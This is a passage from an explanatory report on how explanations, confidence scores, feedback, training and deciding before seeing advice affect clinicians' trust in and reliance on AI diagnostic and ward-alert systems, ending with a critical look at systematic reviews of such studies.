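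The examples looked more useful when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis. In those cases, accuracy was about 30% with the examples, 15% with the advice alone and 10% with a heatmap. This fits the idea that a way to check the answer helps most when the physician is unsure. The evidence is weak, because each physician saw only three images with each display and gave low-confidence answers to only some of them. Physicians also rated their confidence after seeing the advice. If the examples reassured some who would otherwise have been unsure, the low-confidence groups with and without examples contained different people and images.

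When the AI was right, radiologists did better with the examples than with heatmaps, at about 65% versus 50%. Other physicians performed similarly with both. Radiologists may be better at seeing which features the new X-ray shares with the examples, but the groups compared here were also small.

### Confidence scores, feedback and training

A system can also give clinicians information about how reliable it is. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) examined how the same 28 clinicians reacted to the model's confidence scores. When the model put the probability of its diagnosis below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. A confidence score should have this effect, provided that the model is wrong more often when its score is low.

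The paper also concludes that high scores made clinicians rely on the model too much. Its results don't establish this, because trust and agreement did not rise significantly when the score was high. The table may also contain an error, since a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high scores is reported as statistically significant, while an 8.7-point fall with low scores is not.

Showing the tumour's location with the probabilities raised clinicians' stress by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with showing the suggestion alone, but did not significantly change their ratings of mental demand. An explanation can therefore burden clinicians by adding stress that a question about mental effort would not detect.

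Learning how earlier predictions turned out may help more than an explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which this feedback improved both trust and performance more reliably than making the model interpretable. On Mrs Dunmore's ward, the hospital could send the doctor a weekly list of the patients whose alerts he had answered and what happened to each. Like the hospital's own tests, the list would show him only how reliable the alerts are on average.

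Training also seems promising. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that taught clinicians about a tool, its explanations and its uncertainty. These studies reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. A training session on a ward risk score could include alerts that were right for the wrong reason.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

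Another approach is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before the system shows its answer. Strong and colleagues recommend that systems encourage independent reasoning first, partly to keep clinicians' skills from fading. Their recommendation does not come from a trial, and Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin photographs supports it only weakly.

Committing to an answer first could plausibly help people keep right answers but also make them slower to give up wrong ones. In the example of 100 cases, each percentage point of relative AI reliance adds 0.4 right answers, because there are 40 errors to correct. Each point of relative self-reliance adds only 0.2. If committing first lowered the doctors' relative AI reliance by five points, their relative self-reliance would have to rise by ten points to make up for it. Self-reliance would matter more if wrong advice were more common,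 or if following it did more harm than ignoring right advice.

Clinicians who have already decided may also read explanations differently, and asking them to decide first does not stop them from looking for confirmation afterwards. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, asked 16 doctors and pharmacists from British cancer departments to think aloud while they checked prescriptions with a mock-up of an AI system, some of whose recommendations were wrong. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, some participants skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant or caused delay, while others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

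Naiseh and colleagues then worked with eight other clinicians on ways to get people to engage with explanations. One idea was friction, which means making it harder to act without thinking, for instance by asking a clinician to confirm a decision before the system carries it out. Another was to challenge habits by showing alternatives the clinician might not have considered. The researchers did not test whether these designs improved decisions, and friction would add to the work on a night with 40 alerts.

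The hospital could split the alert in two so that the doctor on call makes his own judgment first. The first part would ask him to assess Mrs Dunmore, and the second would show the 32% figure and the three factors only after he had recorded his impression. The request itself would still tell him that the software had flagged her. He would also have to see her without knowing that her breathing was the main reason for the alert, which could waste time if he had three other patients to see.

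Asking for a first answer also limits what experiments can show, because results from people who have already decided may not carry over to a doctor whose first thought about a patient comes from an alert. The two ratios can't be calculated without a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) split the decision into separate steps.

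### What the reviews counted

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched for studies, up to March 2023, of how AI explanations affect clinicians' trust, and found ten. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect varied with the kind of explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

A hospital can't use these counts to predict how much trust an explanation will produce. Some of the studies used interviews, others used rating scales of different lengths, and one treated radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a sign of trust. The largest study asked 295 physicians about their intention to use explainable AI, but it counts the same as a study with only two physicians. The counts also don't show whether explanations improved decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues as finding no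 effect on trust, even though annotations improved the non-radiologists' accuracy.

Strong and colleagues cover a wider field, with 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare up to October 2025. Only 57 measured trust, and some of those reported more than one of the following effects.

| Effect | Studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Higher stated trust or willingness to use the system | 28 |
| Clinicians relied on the system or changed decisions | 11 |
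| Trust matched the system's competence | 11 |
| Over-reliance, under-reliance or another harmful effect | 10 |
| No effect or a mixed one | 5 |

Forty-one of the 57 studies used questionnaires, and only 17 observed what clinicians did. Six used a measure of calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate, so at least five of the 11 studies in the third row reached their conclusion without one.

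Explanations and displays of uncertainty featured in 53 of the 140 studies. Thirty-eight reported that these features made the system easier to interpret and improved accuracy. Twenty-two found that the format mattered and that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. These groups overlap, so the same study could report both a benefit and a harm.

Strong and colleagues also report that 121 of the 140 studies (86%) had positive results, but they warn against treating that figure as an estimate of how well such systems work. Each study chose its own measure of success, such as accuracy, speed or whether staff liked the software. They could not establish how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their behaviour, because too few studies measured both in comparable ways.

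Raees and Papangelis include only studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, which removes one obstacle to combining the results. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six. But the studies use three different conceptions of appropriate reliance, and 20 of the 22 tested novices.

Reviewers could combine experiments on similar tasks if each published the counts behind the two ratios, such as 24 of 40 errors corrected and 15 of 20 right answers kept. They would still have to allow for how the researchers chose the cases. The same clinicians will show higher relative self-reliance in an experiment where the errors in the advice are glaring than in one where they look plausible.
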